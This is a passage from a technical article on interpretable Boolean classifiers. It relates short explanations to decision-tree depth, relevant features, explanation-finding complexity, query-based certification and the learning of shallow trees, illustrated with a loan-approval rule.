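| k | Most features in a depth-k tree | Most features in a nested k-DNF | Terms with k literals | Upper limit on n in the theorem | Values of n covered |
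|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 35 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 31 | 25 | 126 | 4.6 | none |
| 6 | 63 | 36 | 462 | 20 | none |
| 7 | 127 | 49 | 1,716 | 282 | 49 to 282 |
| 8 | 255 | 64 | 6,435 | 32,768 | 64 to 32,768 |

For k = 4, 5 and 6, the range is empty because n would have to be both at least k² and smaller than k². The theorem first applies at k = 7, for data with 49 to 282 features. Cooper and colleagues' experiments stop at k = 6, so the theorem covers none of the models they trained.

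Part of the reason is that the proof rounds down the number of terms. With the exact figure of 462, the same argument works for k = 6 when n is between 36 and 79, but still not for k = 4 or 5. Nested k-DNFs may outnumber trees in those cases too, since the proof uses only one table and counts trees as different even when they compute the same function.

When n is very large, the size of a family depends mainly on how many features one classifier can use, because each additional feature multiplies the number of choices by roughly n. Cooper and colleagues expect trees to be more numerous in this case, because a tree of depth k can use 2ᵏ − 1 features and a nested k-DNF only k². This is right from k = 5 onwards, but for k = 2, 3 and 4, k² is larger (4 against 3, 9 against 7 and 16 against 15), so nested k-DNFs outnumber trees once n is large enough. For k = 2 they include every tree of depth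 two, since all such trees have the form of two pairs.

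## How far can a qualifying classifier be from a decision tree?

Two features are enough to explain any decision of the loan rule, but a decision tree that computes the rule needs depth four. The gap can widen for larger k, but if every decision of a classifier has an explanation of at most k features, some decision tree of depth at most k² computes the classifier, however many features the data have.

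Buhrman and de Wolf credit this theorem to work from the late 1980s by Blum and Impagliazzo, by Hartmanis and Hemachandra, and by Tardos. It compares finding a decision with a tree to proving that decision with an explanation someone can check. *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* likens proving to a computation that can make lucky guesses, because whoever guesses the right k features need not look at any others. The theorem shows that a tree, which can't rely on lucky guesses, needs to look at no more than k² features.

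### Asking in rounds

Suppose a clerk has a list of the grounds for approval (the terms of a k-DNF for κ) and a list of the reasons for refusal (the terms of a k-DNF for ¬κ). The clerk knows nothing about the applicant and asks about one feature at a time, in rounds:

1. Pick a ground for approval that the answers so far do not contradict. If there is none, refuse.
2. Ask about every feature in this ground that is still open. If all its literals turn out true, approve.
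3. Cross out every reason for refusal that the answers contradict. If none is left, approve.

As noted earlier, every ground for approval contradicts every reason for refusal on at least one feature. The answers so far contradict neither the ground the clerk picks nor any reason for refusal still on the list, so a feature on which the ground and such a reason clash must still be open. The clerk asks about that feature in this round. Each round therefore either eliminates each remaining reason for refusal or leaves it with at least one fewer open feature.

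A reason for refusal has at most k features. After k rounds, any reason still on the list has no open features, so all its literals are true and the clerk can refuse. If the list is empty, the clerk can approve. There are at most k rounds with at most k questions each, and each question depends only on the earlier answers, so the procedure is a decision tree of depth at most k².

With Tomas, the clerk might start from the ground *income* ∧ ¬*debt*. Tomas has an income and an unpaid debt, so this ground fails, and so do the two reasons for refusal that contain ¬*income*. The other two reasons, *debt* ∧ ¬*guarantor* and *debt* ∧ ¬*home*, now have one unchecked feature each. In the second round, the clerk asks about the guarantor and the home. Tomas has neither, so both reasons are true.

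*Boolean Function Complexity Measures* (Cai and Langley, 2020) gives the same proof with the two classes exchanged. Its result is slightly stronger because approvals and refusals may have different limits. If any approval can be explained with C₁ features and any refusal with C₀, the clerk needs at most C₀ rounds of C₁ questions, so a tree of depth C₀ · C₁ exists.

Buhrman and de Wolf also present a version, by Beals and colleagues, that uses contrastive explanations to limit the number of rounds. It replaces C₀ with the largest number of CXps that share no features with each other and belong to the same input. This number is never more than k, because an AXp contains at least one feature from every CXp, so an input with b such CXps has no AXp with fewer than b features.

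### Classifiers that need all k² questions

If a lender has k grounds for approval, each with k conditions, and no condition appears twice, then explanations need at most k features. The loan rule is the case k = 2.

Suppose an applicant wants to keep the clerk in doubt for as long as possible. She answers yes unless the clerk asks about the last unchecked condition of a ground, in which case she answers no. When only one question remains, every other ground has failed on a single condition and the last ground has met all its conditions but one, so the remaining answer decides the case. This works whatever order the clerk asks the questions in, so every tree for this lender has depth k².

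Buhrman and de Wolf prove the same thing with polynomials. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the loan rule (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) equals

ab + cd − abcd.

A tree of depth d also gives a polynomial. Each approval leaf contributes the product of the factors x or 1 − x along its path, and the polynomial is the sum of these products. No product has more than d features. Each function has only one polynomial in which no feature occurs twice in a product. For the loan rule, that polynomial contains a product of four features, so the tree must have depth at least four. For k grounds with k conditions each, the longest product has k² features, so the tree must have depth at least k².

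The stronger limit C₀ · C₁ is also exact. Kayal and colleagues work out the explanations for the *Tribes* function, which divides the features into m blocks of l features and returns 1 if every block contains at least one 1. For example, a lender might have m requirements, each of which an applicant can meet in l ways. The l features of a block with no 1 are enough to explain a refusal, and an approval takes m features, one 1 from each block. The applicant's delaying tactic, with yes and no swapped, again forces the clerk to ask about all l · m features. With ten requirements and two ways to meet each, explanations have up to ten features and the shallowest tree has depth 20, far below the 100 allowed by the limit k².

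Other qualifying classifiers are much closer to shallow trees. Cooper and colleagues note that a majority vote among 2k − 1 features needs a tree of depth 2k − 1. For k = 4, that is seven tests instead of 16.

### Few distinct explanations

Requiring a short explanation for every decision also limits how many different explanations are needed. Cooper and colleagues prove that a k-AXp-interpretable classifier has a k-DNF with at most kᵏ terms. The same holds for its complement, so 2kᵏ explanations are enough to cover all decisions. For k = 3, that is at most 54 explanations, whether the data have 20 features or 20,000.

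Let N be the number of grounds for approval with at most k literals, where every ground is an AXp and so has no superfluous literals. Assume the lender refuses at least one applicant, and take a reason for that refusal with at most k literals. Each of the N grounds contradicts this reason, so each contains the opposite of one of the reason's literals. There are at most k such opposites, so one of them, ℓ₁, occurs in at least N/k of the grounds. We keep only the grounds that contain ℓ₁.

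If ℓ₁ does not guarantee approval, the lender refuses some applicant for whom ℓ₁ is true. A reason for that refusal has at most k literals and does not contradict ℓ₁, so each ground we kept must contradict it on some other feature. By the same counting, a second literal, ℓ₂, occurs together with ℓ₁ in at least N/k² grounds. We continue until the chosen literals guarantee approval. This takes at most k steps, because some ground contains all the chosen literals, and no ground has more than k literals.

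At that point, only one ground can contain all the chosen literals, since any further literal would be superfluous. After j steps, at least N/kʲ grounds contain them, so N/kʲ ≤ 1 and therefore N ≤ kʲ ≤ kᵏ.

The lender with k separate grounds of k conditions reaches this limit. If an applicant fails exactly one condition in each ground, an explanation of the refusal must include all k failed conditions, because meeting any one that was left out would complete a ground. There are kᵏ ways to choose one failed condition from each ground, and each choice gives a refusal with a different single explanation. For k = 2, these explanations are the lender's four reasons for refusal.

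Cooper and colleagues show that one class can need kᵏ terms, which leaves open whether both classes can need that many at once. When k = 2, the two classes cannot both need four terms. In every form on the complete list, either one class needs at most two terms and the other at most four, or each needs at most three, so six explanations are always enough.

Any decision tree for this lender needs at least kᵏ refusal leaves, because no two of these applicants can share one. The path to a shared leaf would have to include the failed conditions of both, which come to more than k, but each applicant fails only k. A tree that goes through the grounds one by one has 7 leaves in total for k = 2, 40 for k = 3 and 341 for k = 4, while the written rule for k = 4 is four lines with four conditions each.

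Even when a classifier has a decision tree of moderate depth, the tree can be a poor way to write it down. *Greedy Algorithm for Inference of Decision Trees from Decision Rule Systems* (2024) reports a similar result for systems of if-then rules. The depth of the best tree can be much smaller than the number of features in the rules, but in many cases the number of nodes grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the rule system.

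### How many features can matter?

A feature is relevant if changing it alters the decision for at least one input. A classifier with a tree of depth k has at most 2ᵏ − 1 relevant features. How many can a k-AXp-interpretable classifier have? The limit of kᵏ⁺¹ used earlier comes from counting kᵏ terms with k literals each. For k = 3 it is 81. Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, proves a much lower limit:

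relevant features ≤ ½ · 4ᵏ,

which is 32 for k = 3.

The proof gives each relevant feature i a weight of ½ to the power sᵢ. To define sᵢ, it looks at each pair of inputs that differ only in i and get different decisions, and adds the sizes of the two inputs' smallest AXps. The largest of these sums is sᵢ. If every input has an AXp with at most k features, sᵢ is at most 2k, so every weight is at least 1/4ᵏ. If the weights also add up to at most ½, there are at most ½ · 4ᵏ relevant features.

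To see that the total is at most ½, first fix some other feature j. This splits the classifier into two smaller ones, one with j = 0 and one with j = 1. The weight of i in the original classifier is at most the average of its weights in the two smaller ones, for the following reasons:

- If i is relevant in both, its weight does not fall in either, because fixing a feature never makes the smallest explanations longer.
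- If i is relevant only when j = 1, take two inputs that differ in i and get different decisions. Changing j to 0 would make their decisions equal, so it changes exactly one of the two decisions. Every AXp of that decision contains j and gets shorter by one once j is fixed. The weight of i at least doubles in this half, which makes up for its weight of 0 in the other half.

Now take the smallest AXp of any input, and let h be its size. Each of its features has a weight of at most 1/4ʰ, because no input has a smaller AXp, so together they weigh at most h/4ʰ. For the remaining features, average over all 2ʰ ways of fixing the features in the AXp. One way makes the classifier constant, which leaves no weight at all. The others leave classifiers with fewer features, and we can assume that the result already holds for those. The total is therefore at most

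h/4ʰ + (1 − 1/2ʰ) · ½.

Since h/2ʰ is never more than ½, the first part is at most ½ · 1/2ʰ, and the sum is at most ½.

### A vote with tie-breaks

No one seems to know the maximum number of relevant features for k = 3, but it is at least ten. Suppose four loan officers vote on each application, and three votes on the same side decide it. If the vote is tied, the lender decides by asking a tie-break question that depends on which two officers voted yes. There are six possible pairs, so the four votes and six tie-break questions give ten features.

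| Votes | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| three or four yes | approve | three yes votes |
| two yes, tie-break yes | approve | the two yes votes and the tie-break |
| two yes, tie-break no | refuse | the two no votes and the tie-break |
| none or one yes | refuse | three no votes |

Three features are enough to determine the decision in every row. In the second row, for example, the two yes votes and the favourable answer to that pair's question guarantee approval. If both other officers vote no, the tie-break approves the loan, and if either votes yes, a majority approves it. The third row works the same way with yes and no exchanged.

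All ten features are relevant and a tree of depth three has at most seven, so no such tree computes this rule. The rule is also outside the other families described so far. It is not a nested 3-DNF, because those have at most nine features. It also fails the condition on induced matchings, because each of the six tie-break questions occurs in only one term, and every 3-DNF for the rule must contain all six of these terms. The complement fails this condition for the same reason.

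A tree of depth five is enough, however, because each decision depends only on the four officers' answers and the one tie-break question that applies. Depth four is not enough, because the rule is monotone, meaning that changing a no to a yes never turns an approval into a refusal, and Wellens proves that a monotone classifier with a tree of depth four has at most six relevant features. This rule has ten, which is the maximum for depth five.

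The rule is a *monotone address function*, a construction that Wellens credits to Wegener. Wellens describes it for odd numbers of voters, but it also works for even numbers. With 2k − 2 voters and a separate tie-break question for each possible even split, explanations have at most k features. The number of relevant features is 2k − 2 plus the number of ways to choose k − 1 voters out of 2k − 2. This total grows roughly like 4ᵏ/√k, so Wellens's limit grows at the right rate up to a factor of about √k. Wellens conjectures that no monotone function does substantially better.

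| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree depth that is always enough, k² | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| terms per class that are always enough, kᵏ | 4 | 27 | 256 |
| most relevant features, tree of depth k | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| most relevant features, nested k-DNF | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| relevant features, vote with tie-breaks | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| Wellens's limit on relevant features, ½ · 4ᵏ | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| limit from counting terms, kᵏ⁺¹ | 8 | 81 | 1,024 |

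Some classifiers reach the values in the first two rows. The limits on relevant features are less exact. The true maximum is four for k = 2, between 10 and 32 for k = 3, and between 26 and 128 for k = 4.

### What the bounds mean for families

For a family of classifiers with yes/no features, these three conditions are equivalent:

1. One constant limits the size of the explanations that its members need.
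2. One constant limits the depth of the trees that its members need.
3. One constant limits the number of relevant features of its members.

The published theorem on depth shows that the first condition implies the second, with k² in place of k. The second implies the third because a tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ − 1 tests, and so uses at most that many features. Wellens's theorem derives the third directly from the first, with a better constant. The third implies the first because an AXp contains only relevant features. The three conditions are therefore equivalent. Cooper and colleagues publish a closely related result as a corollary: a family is interpretable exactly when some constant limits the total number of literals that its members need when written as DNFs.

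For yes/no features, the equivalence means that every interpretable family, including any not yet invented, consists of trees of bounded depth, though with a larger constant. For example, all nested 3-DNFs are trees of depth at most nine, and so is the vote with tie-breaks.

The bare definition asks only whether some constant limit on explanation size exists, so it cannot distinguish between qualifying families. It admits trees of depth three, nested 3-DNFs and all functions of ten features. Comparing families with the same k is more useful. At k = 3, the definition allows the loan officers' vote, but trees of depth three cannot express it. A tree of depth five can, but its depth guarantees only explanations of at most five features, while the vote needs at most three.

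For small k, the limit on relevant features restricts what a model can learn. With k = 3, a classifier trained on 10,000 yes/no features has to ignore at least 9,968 of them. If the evidence is spread thinly over thousands of features, such as the pixels of an image, no classifier with such short explanations can use it all. The restriction loosens quickly as k grows. Wellens's formula allows 2,048 relevant features for k = 6 and 524,288 for k = 10.

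### Features with many values

The equivalence fails when features can have any number of values. Suppose a lender serves N trades and has one yes/no check for each, such as a hygiene certificate for bakers or a licence for electricians. The applicant's trade is a single feature with N values, and it determines which check decides the application. Every decision can then be explained with two features, the applicant's trade and the result of that trade's check. For example, a baker is refused because she is a baker and has no hygiene certificate. But the classifier depends on N + 1 features, and N can be arbitrarily large.

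The family of these lenders, one for each N, is therefore interpretable with k = 2, although no constant limits the number of relevant features. This seems right, because the baker's explanation is just as easy to understand if the lender also has rules for a thousand other trades.

The theorem on depth still holds if a test can have one branch for each value of a feature. The clerk's procedure works because a ground for approval and a reason for refusal must require different values of some feature, and asking about that feature determines its value. So a family has bounded explanation size, and counts as interpretable, exactly when its multiway trees have bounded depth. The selector classifier has a multiway tree of depth two, which tests the trade first and then the check for that trade. With two-way tests on the trade, the depth would grow with N.

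The limit of kᵏ terms does not hold when features can have more than two values. Its proof relies on only one value of a yes/no feature contradicting a given literal. If a feature has q values, q − 1 of them do, and the same counting gives a limit of (k(q − 1))ᵏ terms, which grows with q. For example, the lender with N trades has N different grounds for approval, each with two conditions.

If every feature has at most q values, for some constant q, all three conditions are equivalent again. A multiway tree of depth d then has at most (qᵈ − 1)/(q − 1) tests. For d = 2 this limit is q + 1, the number of relevant features of the lender with q trades. Every multiway tree of depth d computes a function of degree at most d, meaning a sum of functions of at most d features each. *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (Valyuzhenich, 2026) shows that any function of degree at most d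 has at most a constant times qᵈ relevant features, so other functions of this degree cannot have many more relevant features than trees can. The constant depends on q and is 2.854 for q = 3.

Converting the data to yes/no features brings back the original limits, and it can make explanations much longer. Suppose there are 1,024 trades and the lender writes each one as a ten-digit binary number. An explanation then needs 11 features instead of two, because it must include all ten digits and the check. This is a larger version of the function with pointer features from the start. A different code might shorten the explanations, but the classifier would still depend on all 1,024 checks, and by Wellens's theorem some decision would need at least six features.

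Many people would instead create one yes/no column for each trade. If the lender approves anyone who has a yes in some trade's column and passes that trade's check, the baker's two facts no longer guarantee her refusal, because an AXp must also cover applicants who are both bakers and electricians. Her explanation therefore needs one feature for each of the 1,024 trades. With the background knowledge that each applicant has exactly one trade, two features would be enough again.

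## Can the short explanations be found, and can the limit be checked?

If a classifier meets the limit, every applicant has an explanation of at most k features, but the definition doesn't provide a way to find it. Finding the explanation and confirming that the classifier meets the limit both require computation.

### Dropping features one at a time

The usual way to find an AXp is to delete features:

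1. Start with a set of features whose values guarantee the decision. The set of all n features always does.
2. Take one feature and check whether the others still guarantee the decision. If they do, drop it. If not, keep it.
3. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

Suppose the algorithm checks Tomas's features in the order income, debt, guarantor, home. It drops income. It keeps debt, because the lender approves people with no guarantor and no home if they have an income and no debt. It drops guarantor, because an unpaid debt and no home are enough for a refusal, and it keeps home. The result is {debt, home}. If the algorithm had checked home before guarantor, the result would have been {debt, guarantor}.

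One pass is enough because a feature that the algorithm keeps can't become unnecessary later. A smaller set of features never guarantees more than a larger set that contains it.

The order can also affect the length of the result. For the company that passes all four tests in g, the algorithm returns the AXp of size four instead of the one of size three if it considers x first. The difference can be much greater in a larger version of the function with pointer features, where ten pointers select one of 1,024 other features, all of which are 1. If the algorithm considers the pointers first, it drops all ten and must then keep the other 1,024 features, whereas if it considers them last, it keeps only 11 features in total.

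An AXp contains only relevant features, and a k-AXp-interpretable classifier has at most ½ · 4ᵏ of them. For k = 3, the algorithm therefore returns at most 32 features, although three would be enough.

The remedy is to start from a short set, since deletion never adds a feature. In a tree of depth k, the features tested on the input's path form such a set. If both κ and ¬κ are available as k-DNFs, one can start from the features in a term that is true for the input. For k = 3, the bound of Cooper and colleagues implies that the two formulas need at most 54 terms in total, so one can look up an explanation.

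For monotone classifiers, every order works. Blanc and colleagues point out that no AXp of a monotone classifier is longer than its certificate complexity. Suppose S is an AXp of an approval. All its features are 1, because fixing a feature at 0 never helps to guarantee approval. The lender therefore also approves an applicant who has the features in S and no others. If some explanation of her approval left out a feature of S, the lender would also approve someone with only the rest of S, and by monotonicity everyone who has the rest of S. That feature would then be superfluous, but an AXp has no superfluous features. So every explanation of her approval contains all of S, and since at least one has at most k features, so does S. The same argument works for refusals.

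This also covers classifiers that become monotone when we replace some features with their negations, as the loan rule does when we replace "unpaid debt" with "no unpaid debt". All linear models, including scoring systems, can be made monotone this way.

### What a single check costs

The algorithm makes at most n checks, so its running time depends on how long it takes to check whether a set of features guarantees the decision. In a tree, one can cross out every branch that contradicts the fixed features and see whether all the remaining leaves have the same class. Ordyniak and colleagues use this check to find an AXp in polynomial time for a tree of any depth.

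*Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (2021) extends the method to any format that allows three operations in polynomial time: fixing some features, testing whether the resulting function is always 1, and testing whether it is always 0. Ordered binary decision diagrams, which test features in the same order on every path, are one such format.

Finding an AXp for a DNF's decision is intractable unless P = NP. Suppose a DNF has at most three literals in each term and approves a certain applicant. The empty set explains her approval exactly when the formula approves everyone, and deciding whether a formula approves everyone is coNP-complete. (A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that one can check quickly. Here, a single refused applicant is such a proof. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP.) Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that finding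 any AXp, let alone the smallest, is also intractable for rule lists, even if no rule has more than three conditions.

Izza and Marques-Silva prove that even recognising an AXp is hard for random forests. Checking that a set of features guarantees the decision is a coNP question, and checking that it no longer does so if any one of them is removed is an NP question. Yet they compute AXps for forests of realistic size, usually in a fraction of a second, with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Their formula requires the features to have the applicant's values and the forest to return a different class. No values can satisfy it, and the solver finds an AXp by looking for a minimal set of the applicant's values that is enough to make it unsatisfiable.

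### The smallest explanation

Finding the smallest AXp is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. Ordyniak and colleagues prove this with the hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest elements that include at least one from each of several given sets. They build a tree with one feature per element that approves an applicant only if the features with value 1 are exactly the members of one of the sets. The tree refuses an applicant whose features are all 0. Fixing some of her features at 0 guarantees the refusal exactly when those features include a member of every set. For the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, for example, {b, c} is a smallest explanation. A fast method for finding smallest explanations would therefore also solve the hitting set problem quickly, and that problem is NP-hard.

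For a fixed k, one can try every set of up to k features. With 100 features, there are about 167,000 such sets for k = 3 and 1.27 billion for k = 6. A running time such as 2ᵏ · n² would be better, because the exponent of n would not depend on k. Ordyniak and colleagues show that the problem is W[2]-hard, which rules out such an algorithm unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

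Their results for other models depend on what one limits:

| Model | Finding any AXp | Is there an AXp of at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| one decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard, but polynomial for fixed k |
| majority vote of a fixed number of trees | polynomial time | NP-hard, but polynomial for fixed k |
| majority vote of any number of trees with two tests each | coNP-hard | coNP-hard even for fixed k |
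| rule list with at most three conditions per rule | coNP-hard | coNP-hard even for fixed k |
| rule list with a fixed number of rules | polynomial time | polynomial time |

A forest with a fixed number of trees can be merged into one tree. The method is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, do the same with each remaining tree in turn, and label the final leaves by majority vote. Merging five trees with eight leaves each gives a tree with up to 8⁵ = 32,768 leaves.

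Limiting depth keeps the search small for a single tree. At depth four, there are 1,941 sets of up to four features to try, however many features the data have.

None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow (2026) discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) published a refutation of its own, found by a Claude model, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The proof of W[2]-hardness still stands, but the hypothesis implied that the two complexity classes behind that result are different, so its refutation removes one reason to believe that they are. The standard argument that the hitting set problem takes time n to a power proportional to k did assume the hypothesis. The reduction to trees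 extended that lower bound to smallest explanations. Without the hypothesis, the argument no longer rules out that, for deep trees, some search is much faster than trying all sets.

In *Certification with an NP oracle*, Blanc and colleagues give an algorithm for explaining arbitrary classifiers, assuming a solver that can immediately solve any NP problem. The algorithm finds the feature whose change most often flips the decision, giving approved and refused inputs equal weight. It sets this feature to a random value and repeats until the decision no longer depends on the remaining features. About 2k such runs yield an explanation of a given input with at most a constant times k⁵ features. Plain deletion with the same solver guarantees at most ½ · 4ᵏ features, which is a better guarantee for k from 2 to 7.

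For k = 3, a solver can even find the smallest explanation. It tests each feature for relevance by looking for an input where changing that feature flips the decision. At most 32 features are relevant, which leaves at most 5,489 sets of up to three features to check. Without a small k, a solver is much less helpful. Blanc and colleagues prove that even roughly estimating the size of an input's smallest explanation is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem in NPᴺᴾ, a class one level above NP.

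### Classifiers that one can only query

An auditor may only be able to submit inputs to a model and see its decisions. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc and colleagues study how many of these queries are needed to find an explanation of at most k features when the classifier is known to meet the limit.

If the classifier is monotone, one query is enough to check a set. To check whether some of an approved applicant's ones guarantee her approval, we keep those at 1, set everything else to 0 and submit the result. If the lender approves this weakest case, it approves every other case with the same ones. Deletion then takes at most n queries. Blanc and colleagues credit this method to Dana Angluin and reduce the number of queries to the order of k⁸ log n. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) reduces it further to k log n, which is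 the best possible up to a constant factor.

Binary search is enough for this. We list the features on which the applicant has a 1 and find the shortest initial part of the list that guarantees approval. The earlier features in that part don't guarantee approval without the last one, so we keep the last one and discard everything after it. We then search the earlier features again with the kept feature fixed at 1, and repeat until the kept features guarantee approval by themselves. They then form an AXp, which has at most k features because the classifier is monotone. With a million features and k = 3, this takes about 60 queries.

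No method can do much better. Suppose the lender requires three particular conditions out of the million. There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible triples, and in the worst case each yes/no answer rules out at most half of those remaining. Any method therefore needs at least 58 queries for some triples.

Without monotonicity, the number of queries must be at least of the order of 2ᵏ. Blanc and colleagues prove this without relying on any unproven assumption. To see why, suppose the lender approves only applicants with a secret combination of values on k secret features. Every explanation of a refusal contains at least one of those features. But a query has only a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of matching the secret combination, and until one does, the answers give almost no information about which features matter.

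Random queries also work, but more of them are needed. Each query rules out the sets of k features on which the random input agrees with the applicant but gets the other class. If a set does not guarantee the decision, a random input agrees with the applicant on it with probability 1/2ᵏ, and an input that agrees gets the other class with probability at least 1/2ᵏ. Each query therefore rules out such a set with probability at least 1/4ᵏ, so with n features the number of queries needed is on the order of 4ᵏ · k log n. (Blanc and colleagues give 2ᵏ instead of 4ᵏ, but their proof leaves out the probability of agreement.) For 100 features and a 1% risk of error, about 1,060 queries are enough for k = 3, and about 104,000 for k = 6.

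### Checking the limit

A decision tree's depth is enough to show that the tree meets the limit with k equal to that depth. Formulas, forests and neural networks have no comparable number that can be read directly from the model.

Even for DNFs with at most three literals per term, checking the limit is coNP-complete for every fixed k. To show hardness, let ψ be any such formula, and suppose a lender approves everyone who satisfies ψ or meets at least one of k + 1 extra grounds. If ψ is always true, the lender approves everyone, and the empty set explains every decision. If some applicant makes ψ false and meets none of the extra grounds, any explanation of her refusal must include the fact that she fails each of the k + 1 grounds, which exceeds the limit. So the lender's rule meets the limit exactly when ψ is always true.

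The problem is in coNP because a violation has a proof that is quick to check. It consists of an input v and, for each set of at most k features, another input that agrees with v on that set but gets the other class. For a fixed k, the number of sets is polynomial in n, so the proof's size is too. *Boolean Derivative Certificates and Maximal ANF Terms* (2026) uses the same kind of proof for the related problem of finding a small set of features such that, for every setting of the other features, an odd number of settings of the set give output 1.

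Forests are no easier to check than DNFs, because one can turn any DNF into a forest that computes the same function. Neural networks are no easier either, because they can compute a DNF using one hidden unit per term. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) uses such translations to extend hardness results about explanations to decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. If k is not fixed, the problem may be even harder, and Blanc and colleagues left its exact difficulty open in 2022.

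A solver can still check the limit for small k. For k = 3, the first step is to count the relevant features, because a classifier with more than 32 fails. With 32 or fewer, there are at most 41,729 terms of up to three literals over these features. The next step is to find the terms that guarantee approval or guarantee refusal. The solver then searches for an input that makes none of them true. Such an input has no explanation of three or fewer features, so the classifier meets the limit if no such input exists. For k = 4, the number of terms can reach 173 million.

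Queries alone can't confirm the limit unless they cover almost every input. If a classifier refuses everyone, the empty set of features explains every decision. If another classifier approves only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, explaining that approval takes all n features. An auditor who hasn't tried that input can't tell the two classifiers apart.

Test data can be misleading for the same reason. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies which inputs can be removed from a model without changing any of its decisions. Checking a single removal is coNP-complete for models given as circuits. One example is a decision tree that recognises digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction, but reproducing the predictions for all 4¹⁶ combinations takes 15. Simas showed that 15 are needed by comparing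 pairs of leaves instead of going through every combination. If two leaves have different predictions and some values of the remaining blocks are compatible with both, the other blocks cannot all be removed.

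## How are such models learned, and how accurate are they?

Checking whether an arbitrary model meets the limit is hard, so it is easier to learn a model from a family known to meet it. For a fixed k, this has been partly possible since 1987. Rivest's algorithm can learn any k-AXp-interpretable function from examples, but it returns a decision list whose rules have at most k conditions, and that list may not itself meet the limit. Such lists can express every k-AXp-interpretable function because each function can be written as a k-DNF, and a k-DNF becomes a list when each term is a rule for approval and the default is refusal.

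The algorithm builds the list from the top:

1. Go through the terms with at most k literals until one is true for some of the remaining examples, all of the same class.
2. Add a rule that gives this class to every case for which the term is true.
3. Remove the examples that the rule covers, and start again with the rest until none are left.

If some list L of this kind fits all the data, no earlier choice can leave the algorithm without a valid term to choose. At any stage, the first rule in L that applies to a remaining example correctly classifies every remaining example it applies to. Those examples therefore all belong to the same class, so the algorithm can choose that rule's term. With 100 features and k = 3, there are about 1.3 million terms to check, which a computer can do easily.

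However, the list's explanations may be long. Suppose a lender looks only at income, but the data have 50 features. The sample contains one approved applicant, with a yes on every feature, and 49 refused applicants, each with a no on income and on a different one of the other features. If the algorithm tries the other 49 features first, it writes 49 rules, each refusing applicants with a no on one feature. The list fits every example, but explaining an approval now takes 49 features instead of one. Rivest mentions that one could always choose the term that covers the most examples, which would find the income rule here. But finding the shortest list that fits the data is NP-hard in general.

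A list that agreed with the lender on every possible applicant would have the same short explanations as the lender's rule. The trouble comes from the sample, and the family of lists is so large that a sample has to be big to pin down the right one. The bound that Rivest uses shows how big. A classifier with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the family has N classifiers, the chance that any such bad classifier fits the whole sample is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

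m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 20 features and k = 2, there are 801 possible terms. A decision list can leave out each term or pair it with either class, and it can put the terms in any order, so N is at most 3⁸⁰¹ · 801!. For an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 54,000 examples. But the complete list for k = 2 shows that every 2-AXp-interpretable classifier has one of three forms with four literals, so there are at most 3 · 40⁴ = 7.68 million candidates. A program can try them all, and 189 examples are enough for the same error rate and confidence. For k = 3, nobody has such a list, and up to 32 features could matter, so trying every candidate is infeasible.

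The algorithm also needs data that some list fits perfectly. Rivest left noisy data as an open problem, and most real data are noisy. Practical methods therefore allow some errors on the training data and try to keep them few.

### Learning shallow trees

CART builds a tree from the root down. At each node it chooses the test that makes the two resulting groups as pure as possible, and it never revises a choice. Its usual measure is Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a share p of the examples were approved. The method is fast, but it can go wrong, as the rule g for companies and private borrowers shows.

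Suppose the training data are all 32 possible applicants, of whom g approves eight. The best tree first tests whether the applicant is a company. But a quarter of companies and a quarter of private borrowers get the loan, so this test makes the groups no purer. Testing a₁ splits the applicants into groups with approval rates of 3/8 and 1/8, so CART starts with a₁ or one of the other three tests, which are equally good. Stopped at depth three, its tree misclassifies four applicants. It needs depth five and 12 leaves to classify them all correctly, while the best tree has depth three and six leaves.

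An optimal-tree solver minimises the number of training errors over all trees of a given depth. Let E(S, d) be the fewest errors that a tree of depth d can make on a set S of examples. For d = 0, this is the size of the smaller class. Otherwise,

E(S, d) = min over features f of [ E(S with f = 0, d − 1) + E(S with f = 1, d − 1) ].

Once a test splits the examples, the two halves can be solved separately. The solver can store each result and reuse it, because different orders of tests lead to the same group of examples. Each group corresponds to a term, and with 100 features there are about 1.3 million terms of up to three literals, 64 million of up to four and 2.5 billion of up to five. The problem is still NP-hard if the depth can grow.

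The largest comparison of the two approaches is *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* by van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), who trained both on 109 datasets with two classes and at most 50 features. On new data, optimal trees were more accurate than CART trees of the same maximum depth by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large.

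Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees were better than those built by CART. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to whether the studies gave CART the same depth limit as the optimal trees. They also find that optimal trees overfit small datasets unless their size is tuned, and several earlier comparisons skipped this step.

More data doesn't make up for choosing splits greedily, as CART does. On artificial data generated from trees of depth three, CART with a depth limit of four levelled off at 98% accuracy as the number of examples grew. Without the limit it reached 100%, but its trees had 11 leaves on average when eight would have been enough.

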